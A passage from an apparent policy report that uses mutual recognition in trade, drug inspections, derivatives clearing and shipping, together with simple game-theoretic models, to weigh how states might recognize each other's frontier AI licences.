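| Electrical safety | 24 months | Never began |
| Medical devices | 3 years, plus a 2-year extension | Defunct in 2003 |
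| Drug-factory inspections | 3 years | Never fully implemented; revived in 2017 |

Correia de Brito and colleagues calculate that the annexes that worked covered only around 20% of the relevant trade, measured at 1995 levels and excluding boats.

Recognition was easiest in telecoms, because the industry already relied on international standards and its supply chains crossed so many borders that delays were expensive. The boat annex mattered less, because American boatbuilders already had European certifiers they knew and saw little reason to switch. The annex covered only safety, so it stopped working after the EU added noise and emissions limits to its boat law. An AI agreement could lapse in the same way if one side added a new category of risk.

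The electrical safety annex failed because the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wouldn't rely on European officials' choice of laboratories. Under the annex, OSHA was supposed to leave site visits in Europe to the European authorities. OSHA then received applications from 15 countries, many of them not in English, and concluded that the Europeans had passed them on without much review. It rejected some as incomplete, insisted on visiting the laboratories itself and began to charge for the work. The Commission considered this a breach of the agreement.

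OSHA had fair reason for doubt, since paperwork was missing and it would have been answerable for an unsafe product. But a joint committee could have sorted out the translations, and the one set up for this purpose hardly functioned. The EU also needed the annex much more than the US did, because American exporters could enter the European market with little more than a declaration that their products complied. Part of the American electrical industry opposed the annex because OSHA's certification kept competitors out.

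The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was unwilling to give up control even over low-risk medical devices. The annex on drug factories required the US and the EU to find each other's regulatory systems equivalent within three years. The FDA therefore had to study EU law and then each member state's legislation, inspectors and practices, and it complained that it had received too little money to do so. Canada evaluated the same 15 European systems in less time, so a willing regulator could do the work.

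By 2004 the Commission had decided to seek no more agreements of this type with the US. It observed that a political deal can't guarantee results when an independent agency has to carry it out. That same year, however, the two sides signed an agreement covering 49 types of marine equipment with little difficulty. Both already followed the rules of the International Maritime Organization.

### Drug inspections, second attempt

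The drug annex recovered because the regulators did the work that the 1998 timetable had assumed. In 2012 the US Congress allowed the FDA to share trade secrets from inspections with foreign governments that could protect them. In 2014 the EU invited FDA staff to watch its internal audits of national regulators. The FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023) describes how FDA staff observed an audit that used 78 indicators and included factory visits. They then assessed each country themselves, reading its conflict-of-interest policies, sample inspection reports and inspectors' training records.

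The EU and the US also stopped arguing about a shared test. Under the *Amended Sectoral Annex for Pharmaceutical Good Manufacturing Practices (GMPs)*, the EU makes an "equivalence assessment" and the US a "capability assessment". To count as capable, a regulator needs legal powers, adequate resources, trained inspectors, control of conflicts of interest and the means to act against bad products, but its procedures can differ from the FDA's.

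The new annex took effect in November 2017. The FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* lists seven of today's 27 member states as having recognition for human medicines on the first day. The FDA recognized the rest as each passed its assessment, finishing in July 2019. Some approvals were partial. Malta's excludes sterile drugs, and Slovakia's covers only certain ingredients for oral medicines.

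According to the European Medicines Agency's *Mutual recognition agreements (MRA)*, updated in June 2026, recognition for veterinary medicines became fully operational on May 29, 2026, but vaccines for people and medicines made from blood plasma remain outside. The pandemic delayed the decision on including them, and the two sides still need to set a new date. Since October 2025, European regulators have also been able to rely voluntarily on FDA inspections in third countries, according to GaBI Online's *EU accepts results from FDA GMP inspections for sites outside the US* (2026).

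As a result, European importers no longer have to retest each batch of covered American medicines if they verify that the manufacturer did the tests in the US. The FDA says duplicate inspections have become the exception and that it can send inspectors to riskier factories instead. It can still inspect any European site, and it can act differently from a European regulator on the same facts.

The recognition also covers only routine inspections of how a factory makes drugs. Each side still decides for itself whether a drug is safe and effective enough to sell. The nearest AI equivalent would be for B to accept A's inspection of a developer's security and record-keeping but still make its own decision about each model.

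The original agreement took 21 years from signing to full operation for most human medicines. The second attempt took about five years from the first observed audits. Those five years, longer than ChatGPT has been on the market, are a fairer estimate of how long the work takes when regulators cooperate.

### The promised cybersecurity agreement

In August 2025 the EU and the US committed to negotiate a mutual recognition agreement on cybersecurity, as part of the trade framework set out in the European Commission's *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework* (2025). The German Marshall Fund, a think tank, notes that the framework isn't legally binding.

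The EU acted first on the tariff part of the EU-US deal. EUbusiness' *EU gives final approval to EU-US trade tariffs deal* (2026) reports that the EU Council adopted the necessary regulations on June 25, 2026. Two days earlier, DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's European trade association, was still asking the two sides to turn the cybersecurity commitment into something they could implement, in *A practical path to EU-US cybersecurity mutual recognition* (2026).

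DIGITALEUROPE wants them to begin with test results for a few clearly defined product types, using the 1998 agreement and the EU's existing law on radio equipment. Its members would save money, but the proposal is still sensible on the evidence because it starts in a sector where recognition already works. It would do little for frontier AI directly, because it concerns connected products and does not cover how to test what a model can do.

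### Effects on trade and costs

More than 130 mutual recognition agreements exist, according to an OECD study by Correia de Brito and colleagues. Governments rarely report how much exporters use them, so the study combined an inventory of agreements with case studies and a review of earlier research. It also examined 99 regional trade agreements involving eight OECD economies. Nearly half of these agreements promoted recognition of test and certification results.

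The research it reviewed mostly finds that recognition increases trade, but the evidence is thin. Only three econometric studies of mutual recognition agreements existed by mid-2009. Two found a positive effect. The third found no effect from the EU's agreement with Australia, but it used data from only two or three years after the start, in sectors with little trade. Another nine studies used interviews, surveys or cases, and six of those found a clear gain.

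Orefice, Piermartini and Rocha later compared regional trade agreements with and without commitments on technical barriers, and found that such commitments raised trade by about 7%. That figure covers every kind of commitment, so it doesn't estimate the effect of recognition alone. Harmonizing rules or standards tended to raise trade more than recognizing them did, but for testing and certification, recognition did better than harmonized procedures. This suggests that A and B would gain most from shared rules, but wouldn't need to merge their laboratories to benefit.

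Chen and Mattoo found that when a mutual recognition agreement applied only to goods originating in its member states, exports from excluded countries, mainly poorer ones, tended to fall. Few agreements have this restriction. An AI agreement might cover only models trained in its member states, which would put developers from elsewhere at a disadvantage even if their models had passed the same tests.

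The savings from recognizing tests are also limited. One set of estimates put the cost of non-tariff barriers at 21.5% of the value of American goods exports to the EU and 25.4% in the other direction. Correia de Brito and colleagues think repeated testing and certification accounts for only a few percentage points of that, and most of the cost comes from satisfying different rules. The estimated barriers were still 19.1% and 22.9% in telecoms, where recognition was working, but only 6.5% in electrical goods, where it had failed. The two sectors differ in many other ways, but the comparison shows that large costs can remain even when tests are recognized.

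These figures may understate the benefit to AI developers because they leave out the cost of reaching the market late. A delay of a few months would matter a lot to a company whose newest model will soon be out of date. But recognition tends to help newcomers more than large exporters, which already work with assessors, and most frontier developers are large companies.

Governments need staff time to negotiate recognition, assess foreign bodies and keep checking them. Japan found this burdensome enough that in some sectors it preferred to choose foreign assessors on its own, although it had approved only seven.

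None of this research measures whether recognition makes people safer. Correia de Brito and colleagues conclude that existing agreements have little, if anything, to do with managing risks across borders. A 7% rise in trade would not compensate a country for admitting a dangerous model.

### Conditions for success

Recognition seems to depend most on how similar the two sides' rules are. The EU's agreements on drug manufacturing show this within one industry. Of the seven partners listed by the European Medicines Agency, only Switzerland, which has aligned much of its product law with the EU's, has recognition for advanced therapies such as gene treatments. Alignment alone wasn't enough, though, since Israel also adopted the relevant EU rules and its agreement excludes these therapies.

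A recognition agreement that starts narrow can expand later. Japan's drug agreement with the EU began in 2004 with a limited scope and added sterile and biological products in 2018. The EU's 1998 agreement with the US, by contrast, bundled six sectors so that each side could claim a balanced deal. When electrical safety stalled, the dispute threatened the other annexes too. This is a reason to keep any AI agreement separate from a wider trade deal, where a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the sharing of safety tests.

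The regulators themselves have to want the agreement. Presidents and chief executives backed the 1998 deal, but this did not persuade OSHA or the FDA. Correia de Brito and colleagues advise regulators in high-risk sectors to settle what recognition will require before formal talks begin, and to allow plenty of time for joint visits and information exchange. Someone has to pay for this work before either side saves anything. A legislature that told its AI safety institute to recognize foreign tests without increasing its budget would put it in the same position as the FDA.

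Correia de Brito and colleagues also suggest that agreements should be easier in new fields, where regulators are not yet attached to their own procedures, and harder in heavily regulated ones. Frontier AI is new, which helps negotiators, but the harms that worry its regulators are at least as serious as those from a badly made drug. Because the field is new, a visiting inspector would also find few past inspections to review, and the FDA relied heavily on such records when it decided which European regulators to trust.

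## How does equivalence work in financial regulation, and what has it delivered?

Trade officials mostly recognize each other's tests and certificates. Financial regulators have gone further and rely on foreign rules and supervision, usually through equivalence determinations that one side makes alone. By July 2019 the European Commission had made more than 280 of these decisions for over 30 countries, and it had not yet used all of the roughly 40 provisions of EU law that allowed them. Its website now groups the decisions under eleven laws but gives no total. The Commission is still adding decisions, and in October 2025 it accepted New Zealand's rules on benchmarks, the reference figures that set payments in many loans and funds (European Commission, *Commission adopts equivalence decision for New Zealand's financial benchmarks*, 2025).

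The European Commission says that EU equivalence decisions increase market access for foreign firms in only a few cases. Often they help the EU's own firms instead. The European Banking Authority (EBA, 2025) monitors 26 jurisdictions whose bank regulation the EU treats as equivalent. EU banks can hold less capital against their business in those jurisdictions, but banks from those jurisdictions gain no right to open in the EU.

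### How the EU decides

A foreign government can ask for an assessment but can't insist on one. If the Commission agrees, it weighs the likely benefit to EU firms, talks to the foreign regulator and usually takes technical advice from the EU authority for banking, securities or insurance. It then tests whether the foreign rules are binding, are effectively supervised and achieve the same results as EU rules. It generally publishes a draft decision for 30 days of comment. For clearing houses, which guarantee trades between other firms, officials from the member states then vote. Each foreign clearing house must also apply to the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) for recognition.

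The Commission most closely examines countries whose firms do a lot of business in the EU, because a mistake about them would do the most damage. It may set an expiry date on an equivalence decision if the foreign regime is new or if the Commission wants to see how well the supervisors cooperate. For frontier AI, the same approach would put the United States under the closest scrutiny, since most of the leading developers are there, but the US government is also the one that could most easily refuse to answer questions.

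After an equivalence decision, the EU authorities monitor the foreign regime and send confidential reports every year. The EU's insurance authority visited Bermuda to see how the regime worked there. But monitoring many countries closely takes a lot of staff. The European Banking Authority's first round of monitoring, in 2021, covered only some of the jurisdictions on its list. Its latest round covers all 26, but in less detail and with the help of a questionnaire.

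The European Commission repealed equivalence decisions for the first time in 2019, for credit rating agencies. The EU had tightened its law on these agencies in 2013. Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore decided that matching the new law wasn't worth it for the amount of business involved, so they lost their status even though their own rules were no weaker than before. Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico and the United States kept theirs. The repeals came six years after the new law. Some of that was presumably time to adjust, but an AI regulator that had just discovered a new danger couldn't wait nearly as long.

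### Substituted compliance in the United States

American regulators use a different method, called substituted compliance, in which a foreign firm satisfies a US rule by obeying a comparable rule at home. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most US derivatives, applies it to clearing houses. A foreign clearing house registers with the CFTC as an American one would. The CFTC then compares its own requirements with those of the home country, and the clearing house can follow the home rule where the two are comparable but otherwise has to follow the American one. The CFTC also requires a memorandum of understanding with the home supervisor.

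Substituted compliance gives the host state more control than the EU's method does. A recognized American clearing house can serve EU customers while following American rules, but a European one that uses substituted compliance remains registered with the CFTC. If it breaks the home rule, it also breaches the CFTC's requirement. California's clause on federal incident reporting works in much the same way.

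Under substituted compliance, state B in the earlier example would license A's developer itself but accept, for example, A's cybersecurity rules in place of its own. B would have to compare the two rulebooks requirement by requirement, which is slow, but it would keep the power to punish the developer directly.

### The dispute over clearing houses

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of wheat. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks and other large firms traded most of them privately, and regulators couldn't easily see who owed what to whom. During the crisis, derivatives losses brought the insurer AIG to the point of collapse. In September 2009, the G20 governments agreed in Pittsburgh that standardized contracts should go through clearing houses by the end of 2012. A clearing house stands between the buyer and the seller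 and pays one if the other defaults.

The United States passed its law in 2010 and the EU followed in July 2012. Both had the same goal, drew on the same international principles and had experienced regulators. A and B would not have all of these advantages in frontier AI. The US and EU still disagreed about whose rules should apply to transatlantic business.

In July 2013 the EU and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) announced a "Path Forward" on cross-border derivatives. Michel Barnier, the EU's commissioner for financial services, called the talks "long and sometimes difficult" (CFTC, 2013). Two months later, G20 leaders meeting in St Petersburg agreed that regulators should be able to defer to each other when the quality of their rules and enforcement justified it, "based on similar outcomes" (G20, 2013). The leaders left each regulator to judge whether the outcomes were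 similar.

ESMA's technical advice, which the Commission received that same month, identified differences between American and European rules. But in February 2014 Mark Wetjen, acting chairman of the CFTC (2014), announced that staff had moved closer on trading platforms, and he spoke of a possible "global race-to-the-top". In October 2014 the EU accepted the clearing-house rules of Australia, Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore. In a statement at the time, published in EU Reporter, Barnier said that work continued on twelve more jurisdictions, including the United States.

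The delay threatened firms on both sides. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2016) explained that without an equivalence decision, American clearing houses couldn't have cleared privately traded derivatives in Europe. EU firms would probably have stopped using these clearing houses anyway, to avoid heavy capital charges. Temporary relief from those charges kept business going while officials talked. A deadline was also approaching, because the EU's first clearing requirements for some interest-rate contracts would take effect on June 21, 2016.

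The CFTC and the European Commission announced an agreement on February 10, 2016, after more than three years of discussion. The CFTC's *The U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the European Commission* (2016) sets out the terms.

### One day's margin or two

Much of the dispute concerned margin, the money that a clearing house collects in case a customer defaults. After a default, the clearing house needs time to sell the customer's positions, and prices may move against it in the meantime. For futures and similar contracts, margin had to cover at least one day of price movements under American rules and two days under European rules.

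The American rule could require more margin than the European one, even though the European rule looks stricter, because the two sides calculated margin on clients' positions differently. Suppose a bank clears trades for two clients, one of whom has bought 100 contracts while the other has sold 80. Under American rules, the clearing house collected margin on the gross position of 180 contracts. European clearing houses typically collected it on the net position of 20. If one day's margin is $1,000 per contract, two days' margin is about $1,400, because the typical size of random price movements grows with the square root of time. The American clearing house would then collect one day's margin on 180 contracts, or $180,000, while the European one would collect two days' margin on 20 contracts, or about $28,000.

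For a bank's own trades, both sides used the net figure. On the same numbers, the American clearing house would collect $20,000 and the European one $28,000, so the European rule was stricter for these trades.

*Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/377* (2016) followed this logic. It accepted the American approach for clients but required two days for positions held on their own account by members, the banks and brokers that deal directly with the clearing house.

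| Issue | American rules | EU rules | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' own futures positions | At least one day, net | At least two days, net | Two days, net |
| Clients' futures positions | At least one day, gross | At least two days, typically net | Accepted as equivalent |
| Margins that fall in calm markets and jump in a crisis | No specific safeguard | One of three safeguards, such as a 25% buffer | A safeguard equivalent to one of the three |
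| Money to survive defaults by members | Enough for the two largest exposures, but only at some clearing houses | Enough for the two largest exposures, at all of them | Enough for the two largest exposures, at every recognized clearing house |

American farm contracts were exempt from the margin conditions. They mattered to farmers and ranchers, and the Commission considered the risk to Europe negligible.

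This is outcome comparison at its best, and it worked because both rules could be expressed in dollars. AI regulators have no common unit for comparing A's tests before release with B's monitoring afterwards.

An American clearing house could meet the conditions by writing them into its internal rules, which become legally binding once the CFTC approves them, so the United States didn't have to change its law. ESMA would check that the rules included them. Only clearing houses under the stricter tier of American regulation could qualify, but others could opt into that tier.

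A similar arrangement might suit frontier AI. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so the EU could recognize only those developers whose frameworks contained extra commitments. California wouldn't need to amend the statute. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the CFTC approves a clearing house's rules in advance, while California doesn't approve frameworks.

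The Europeans made concessions too. ESMA consulted on letting European clearing houses use a client-margin standard closer to the American one, while CFTC staff proposed to treat a majority of EU requirements as comparable and to simplify registration. Both sides promised to work on more detailed international principles. They ended up recognizing each other's rules while making them more alike.

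Giancarlo (2016), a Republican member of the CFTC, thought the stalemate should never have happened. In *Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo on European Union Determination*, he blamed the agency's previous leadership for imposing American trading rules on foreign markets, and complained that officials on both sides had compared texts as if to check whether "the words and font sizes were identical". He had a political interest in blaming his predecessors, and the two sides' margin requirements did differ. But he was probably right that the line-by-line comparison slowed the talks, since the final deal came down to three conditions.

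The settlement also covered less than its publicity suggested. EU equivalence for American trading venues, which the European Commission had promised as part of the deal, took effect on July 22, 2016, according to the industry association FIA (2016). An EU decision on American rules for derivatives that don't go through a clearing house followed in October 2017 (European Commission, 2023). Clearing houses supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the other main American markets regulator, had to wait until January 2021 for *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/85* (European Commission, 2021).

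### Swiss shares

The EU has also used equivalence to put pressure on Switzerland. EU law requires the bloc's investment firms to trade many shares either on EU venues or on foreign exchanges that the Commission considers equivalent. In December 2017 the Commission accepted Swiss exchanges, but only for a year. It said renewal would depend on progress towards a treaty on Switzerland's wider relationship with the EU, which had little to do with how well the exchanges worked.

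The Commission extended the decision by six months, but the Swiss government still didn't sign the treaty, and equivalence expired on June 30, 2019. Switzerland retaliated the next day by banning EU venues from trading Swiss companies' shares. The ban allowed EU firms to keep buying those shares in Zurich, because they had to use an EU or equivalent venue only for shares that regularly traded in the EU. The Swiss exchange gained business from its European competitors.

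The pressure didn't produce a treaty, and Switzerland abandoned the talks in May 2021. In 2024 the EU narrowed its trading rule so that it no longer applied to Swiss shares, and Switzerland lifted its ban the following year.

The Commission openly weighs matters outside finance in its equivalence decisions, but this practice would be harmful in AI safety. Withdrawing recognition should warn customers and other governments that something is wrong with a safety regime. If states also withdrew it over fishing rights or tariffs, people would have less reason to take the warning seriously.

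### London's clearing houses after Brexit

Britain copied the EU's clearing-house law into its own when it left, and the Bank of England kept supervising the same firms, so the two regimes are unusually similar. But the EU has granted Britain equivalence only for short periods. Its decision of September 2020 ran until June 30, 2022, and the next one until June 30, 2025. The current one, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/215* (2025), expires on June 30, 2028.

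Most of the EU's equivalence decisions on clearing houses in other countries have no time limit, according to the law firm Shearman & Sterling's *EU Grants Further Time Limited Equivalence for UK* (2022). It reports that Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, publicly asked why such decisions should have one.

The EU believes it depends too much on London. A single British clearing house handles more than 90% of the centrally cleared trade in euro interest-rate derivatives. The Commission wants EU firms to move some of this business to the EU, and a recent law requires the firms concerned to keep active accounts at EU clearing houses and clear a share of certain contracts there. The three-year limit gives the Commission time to see whether this works, and gives those firms a reason not to assume that access to London is permanent.

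The terms favour the EU. The Commission expects Britain to report every change to its rules on clearing, and it can suspend or revoke the decision at any time. The decision covers only clearing houses authorized in Britain by the end of 2020. In the same document, the Commission complains that the Bank of England's wide powers to withdraw temporary recognition from foreign clearing houses create legal uncertainty.

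The Bank of England is writing a new rulebook. *Bank of England eases CCP capital and margin plans* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the final rules are due in 2027 and that the deadline is April 1, 2028, three months before EU equivalence expires. The Commission will therefore have to judge rules that have barely taken effect. Britain is free to write them as it likes, but the Bank has probably considered how the Commission will view them.

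Yet the EU has never carried out its threat. It adopted the 2020 decision because suddenly losing access to London could have damaged its own financial stability, and it has renewed equivalence whenever the deadline approached. A country whose hospitals and banks relied on one foreign developer's model would be in a similar position. Its officials could legally revoke recognition but would hesitate, and the developer's home state would know that.

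### Can recognition spread beyond a few similar states?

Ethiopis Tafara and Robert Peterson, two SEC officials, made an influential case for recognition in *A Blueprint for Cross-Border Access to U.S. Investors* (2007). Americans were already buying foreign shares in large numbers, often through expensive chains of intermediaries, and the SEC couldn't supervise every market they used. Tafara and Peterson proposed to exempt foreign exchanges and brokers from SEC registration if their home regulation and supervision were comparable. The SEC would first study the home regime and agree to share information with its regulator, and it would keep its power to prosecute fraud. They hoped the prospect of access to American investors would encourage other countries to raise their standards.

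The SEC signed a mutual recognition arrangement with Australia in August 2008. The financial crisis worsened within weeks, and the plan went little further.

Verdier was much less hopeful in his 2011 article, cited in the first section. Under recognition, each state has to protect foreign customers who don't vote in its elections, and it may be tempted to go easy on its own firms, which the other state can't easily detect. He therefore expected recognition to work mainly between similar states. He argued that a large and varied group would need common rules and shared institutions to enforce them. The SEC's record supports him. Since 1991 it has let large Canadian companies sell securities in the United States using mostly Canadian disclosure documents, but it has never extended the system to another country.

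The EU's 280 equivalence decisions cover more than 30 very different countries, but they are weak evidence against Verdier's argument, which was about a more ambitious kind of recognition. The decisions are narrow, one-sided and revocable, and most don't open the market. The derivatives settlement fits his argument better, because it was between two wealthy jurisdictions with similar rules.

Tafara and Peterson were at least partly right that foreign governments change their rules to win or keep recognition. In 2019 the Commission observed that several countries were writing laws on benchmarks, some largely inspired by the EU's. But the five countries that gave up on recognition for credit ratings changed nothing, because the business was too small to justify the work.

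Neither side of the argument fully explains the Swiss and British cases. The EU considered both countries' regimes good enough, and Britain's was almost a copy of the EU's own. This similarity made recognition possible but didn't guarantee that it would last.

### Speed and bargaining power

A one-sided decision can be very fast. The EU accepted Britain's clearing-house rules more than three months before EU law stopped applying in Britain, because it had little to study and stood to lose a lot from delay. The American clearing houses waited years under the same EU law and the same three tests. The time a decision takes therefore reflects how urgently the host state needs it as much as how difficult the assessment is.

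Recognition is less stable for the firms that rely on it. Before withdrawing equivalence, the Commission discusses its concerns with the foreign regulator, which can try to show that its regime still works, but the Commission then decides alone. A developer that relied on B's approval of A would face the same uncertainty, as would the hospitals and companies in B that used its models. The British-Swiss treaty, which combines notice before withdrawal with emergency powers, might suit them better.

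The state that grants equivalence makes the formal decision, but its practical power depends on how well each side can manage without the other. The EU could make American clearing houses accept three conditions because they wanted European customers. It got nothing from Switzerland, which had found a way around the loss of equivalence. In AI, a large market such as the EU could probably get a developer to change its safety framework. If a small licensing state tried the same, the developer might leave instead. Unless the state had a good alternative, it would have to choose between weaker supervision and no access to the model.

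## Does recognition push states toward the weakest regime?

Recognition can raise or lower standards. In 2016, American clearing houses accepted stricter conditions to win EU recognition. But once country B has agreed to accept country A's licences, A can cut its developer's costs by relaxing its rules, and part of the extra risk falls on people in B.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how strong that temptation is. All the numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

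As before, states A and B are each home to one developer, which sells the same model in both markets. A strict licence costs a developer 10 in testing, safeguards and delay, and leaves the world with an expected harm of 4 (the damage from possible accidents, weighted by their likelihood). A lax licence costs 2 and leaves an expected harm of 16. Each state bears half of all the harm, whichever developer causes it, plus its own developer's costs. Each government tries to keep its state's total low.

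Without recognition, A's rules apply to both developers when they sell in A. If A demands strict licences, its own developer pays 8 more, but the two developers' combined harm falls by 24. A's half of that is 12, so strict rules are worth it for A, and the same is true for B. Duplicate testing adds 3 to each developer's costs, so each state bears 17. Neither state can gain by relaxing its rules alone, because its developer would still have to meet the other state's strict rules.

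If the two states recognize each other's licences, the duplicate tests disappear. As long as both stay strict, each bears 14. But A's rules now cover only A's developer. If A turns lax, its developer saves 8 and the world suffers 12 more in harm, of which A bears only 6. A then bears 12 and B bears 20. Each state does better by turning lax, whatever the other does, so both end up lax and each bears 18.

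| Arrangement | How A's total adds up | A bears | B bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recognition, strict rules in both markets | 10 + 3 + half of 8 | 17 | 17 |
| Recognition, both strict | 10 + half of 8 | 14 | 14 |
| Recognition, only A lax | 2 + half of 20 | 12 | 20 |
| Recognition, both lax | 2 + half of 32 | 18 | 18 |
| Recognition with an enforced minimum | 7 + half of 16 | 15 | 15 |

Recognition has left both states slightly worse off, because they saved 3 on tests but then lost 4 through weaker rules. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each side makes the choice that is best for itself, yet both end up worse off than if they had both chosen differently.

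In the last row of the table, A and B agree on a minimum and can enforce it. The minimum licence costs 7 and leaves a harm of 8. Each state still wants the cheapest licence, so both settle at the minimum and each bears a total of 15. That is worse than both staying strict but better than having no recognition.

The outcome depends on how much harm strict rules prevent. Here they prevent 12 per developer, at a cost of 8. If they prevented more than 16, A's half of the benefit would exceed the cost, and A would stay strict under recognition without any threat or minimum. If they prevented less than 8, lax rules would be better for everyone. Recognition does damage only between 8 and 16, but this range widens as more states join. With ten equal states, each would bear a tenth of the harm, so strict rules would have to prevent more than 80 for any state to choose them on its own.

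The example also assumes that the two states are identical, know the expected harm and ignore each other's losses. Officials disagree widely about how dangerous frontier AI is, and a government that thinks the harm is small will see little reason to be strict, with or without recognition. The example leaves out the value of speed too. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models competition between developers, cites work by Armstrong and colleagues on how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. If a lax licence also helped A's developer reach the market first, A would gain more than 2. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues instead that a country which drops its AI rules to win a race hands its adversaries the same dangerous capabilities. If so, A would gain less than it expects, though it might not find out in time.

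### When would losing recognition deter a state?

B can threaten to withdraw recognition if it catches A issuing lax licences. A gains 2 by turning lax, so the threat deters A if the chance of being caught times the loss from withdrawal is more than 2.

Suppose A cheats for a year and B may discover it at the end. If B then withdraws recognition, the duplicate tests return and A bears 17 a year instead of 14. If B restores recognition after one year, A loses 3, and B needs a better than two-in-three chance of catching A to deter cheating. If B waits four years, A loses 12, and a chance of just over one in six is enough.

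A long withdrawal is hard to promise credibly, though, because B's own developer also pays for duplicate tests. B would save 3 a year by forgiving A as soon as A becomes strict again, and A can foresee this. If B depends on A's model, it might not withdraw recognition at all, just as the EU kept recognizing the London clearing houses it depended on.

The chance of detection may also be low. Without changing its published rules, A can cheat by granting exemptions, asking easier questions or understaffing a safety team. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Fudenberg and Koh studied two firms that choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster, and found that hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to hold back. Two governments that can't see what each other's developers are doing would presumably have the same difficulty.

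### What economists have proved

Costinot (2008) proved a similar result for ordinary goods in *A Comparative Institutional Analysis of Agreements on Product Standards*. He assumes two identical countries with one firm each. Both firms sell in both countries, and each can make a cheap, polluting version of a product or a clean version that costs more. The pollution stays in the country where people use the product. Each government cares about its own consumers and its own firm's profits, including those earned abroad.

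Under national treatment, the importing state sets one rule for both firms. It ignores the foreign firm's profits, so it sometimes bans a product whose pollution is too mild to justify a ban. Under mutual recognition, each state sets the rule for its own firm wherever that firm sells. It ignores pollution abroad, so its rules are too loose. The same shift happened in the example, where A stopped controlling B's developer and became responsible for a developer that did half its damage elsewhere.

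Costinot finds that mutual recognition and national treatment lead to the same rules for nearly harmless products and for very harmful ones. Between those extremes, recognition does better for the milder products and national treatment for the more harmful ones. He concludes that countries should prefer national treatment if they trade a lot of goods that do serious harm. For part of the range, each government also prefers to keep its standard as long as the other does, so two states could both keep strict rules without threatening each other.

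In Costinot's model, recognition does no damage for very harmful products, because governments stay strict when they expect serious pollution at home. This result may not apply to frontier AI, even if it is very harmful. A state that hosts a developer has no such reason to stay strict if it expects most of the harm to fall elsewhere or doesn't believe in the harm.

Other assumptions favour recognition. In a model that the economist Robert Staiger co-wrote, firms adapt products to local tastes, and governments misuse regulation to attract firms from abroad. A rule requiring mutual recognition can then produce an efficient result, while national treatment alone can't. But if using a product harms other people in the same country, governments have to coordinate the details of their rules. Frontier AI regulation exists because of harm to other people, so this result is more relevant.

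Banks resemble AI developers more closely than polluting goods do, because a bank licence covers a whole firm and a bank's failure can spread. Marquez and Dell'Ariccia (2001), in *Competition Among Regulators*, assume that each national regulator cares about the stability and efficiency of its banking system and about its banks' profits. They show that regulators who act separately set lower standards than a central one would, and that the damage grows as financial markets become more integrated.

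Dell'Ariccia and Marquez (2006), in *Competition among regulators and credit market integration*, find that countries would all agree to a common regulator that must apply the same standard everywhere only if that standard is higher than the one the strictest country would choose alone. If this holds for AI, the EU would not give up its own rules for a common standard at California's level. A common minimum would be easier to accept, because the EU could still set stricter rules.

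They also find that when more than two countries are integrated, a few of them may be unable to form a partial union, and this can block a wider agreement. Presumably the countries outside the partial union would undercut it. A small club of states with strict AI rules might face the same problem if its members also recognized licences from outside the club.

In *Level Playing Fields in International Financial Regulation*, Morrison and White (2008) assume instead that some regulators are better than others. When bankers can choose where to set up, the better-regulated country attracts the good ones, leaving the other country with a smaller and worse banking sector. A common standard stops this, but it has to suit the weaker regulator, so the better-regulated country loses some of the benefit of its expertise. Morrison and White therefore recommend common rules when countries' regulators have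 similar abilities and separate rules when those abilities are very different.

In this model, the best firms move toward good regulation. A frontier developer might also want a licence from a respected regulator, particularly if it sells to banks or governments that worry about safety. A careless developer has less to gain from a demanding examination.

### A race to the top, or no race

Regulators can also compete by being strict. Haufler and Maier (2017), in *Regulatory competition in capital standards with selection effects among banks*, found that every earlier model of competition over bank capital predicted standards that were too low. Yet several countries had set requirements well above Basel III, the international agreement on how much of their owners' money banks must have at stake. Switzerland required a core capital ratio of 10% from its largest banks, against Basel's 7%, yet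 Swiss banks' share of European lending rose from under 4% in 2008 to 6.5% in 2015.

Haufler and Maier explain this with a model in which borrowers can't judge individual banks but know each country's rules. A strict rule drives out the weakest banks, and borrowers will pay more for loans from those that remain. If governments care equally about banks, taxpayers and consumers, they each set higher standards on their own than they would agree on together. The Swiss figures fit this explanation but don't prove it, since many other things affected European lending in those years.

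Haufler and Maier's model also depends on who pays for failure. They assume that the government of a bank's home country insures its deposits, so that country's taxpayers pay if lax regulation leads to a bank failure. No one insures the world against harm from a frontier AI model, and A's taxpayers would not automatically compensate victims in B. Making A liable for those losses would bring AI closer to the banking case, but it would be hard to get a state to agree to that.

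Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour, the environment, company law and finance. They say a race requires firms to move across borders because of differences in regulation, and governments to write their rules with those moves in mind. They found that both conditions rarely held together. When rules did converge, governments had more often harmonized them deliberately or copied one another. *The Race to the Middle* (2025), a law review article on American states, attributes much of this convergence to companies' demand for familiar rules, the advantages of compatible systems and the wish to avoid federal intervention. American frontier AI laws look more like this convergence than like a race in either direction.

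The survey is good evidence against the simplest fear, that developers will move to the country with the weakest rules. Moving a frontier developer's staff and data centres would be expensive. But no firm moves in the worked example or in Costinot's model. The pressure there comes from each state wanting to help a firm it already has, and recognition creates that pressure even between states that would never compete for new firms.

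### Ships and the flags they fly

Shipping has long relied on a kind of recognition. A ship follows the safety law of the state whose flag it flies, and ports elsewhere generally accept that state's certificates. Many of the leading flag states run open registers, which accept foreign-owned ships with few nationality conditions, as World Ports' *UNCTAD* explains. Owners can therefore choose their regulator without relocating. In January 2025 Greek owners controlled 5,124 ships, but only 562 flew the Greek flag, according to To Vima. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) shows that Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register about 45% of the world fleet's carrying capacity.

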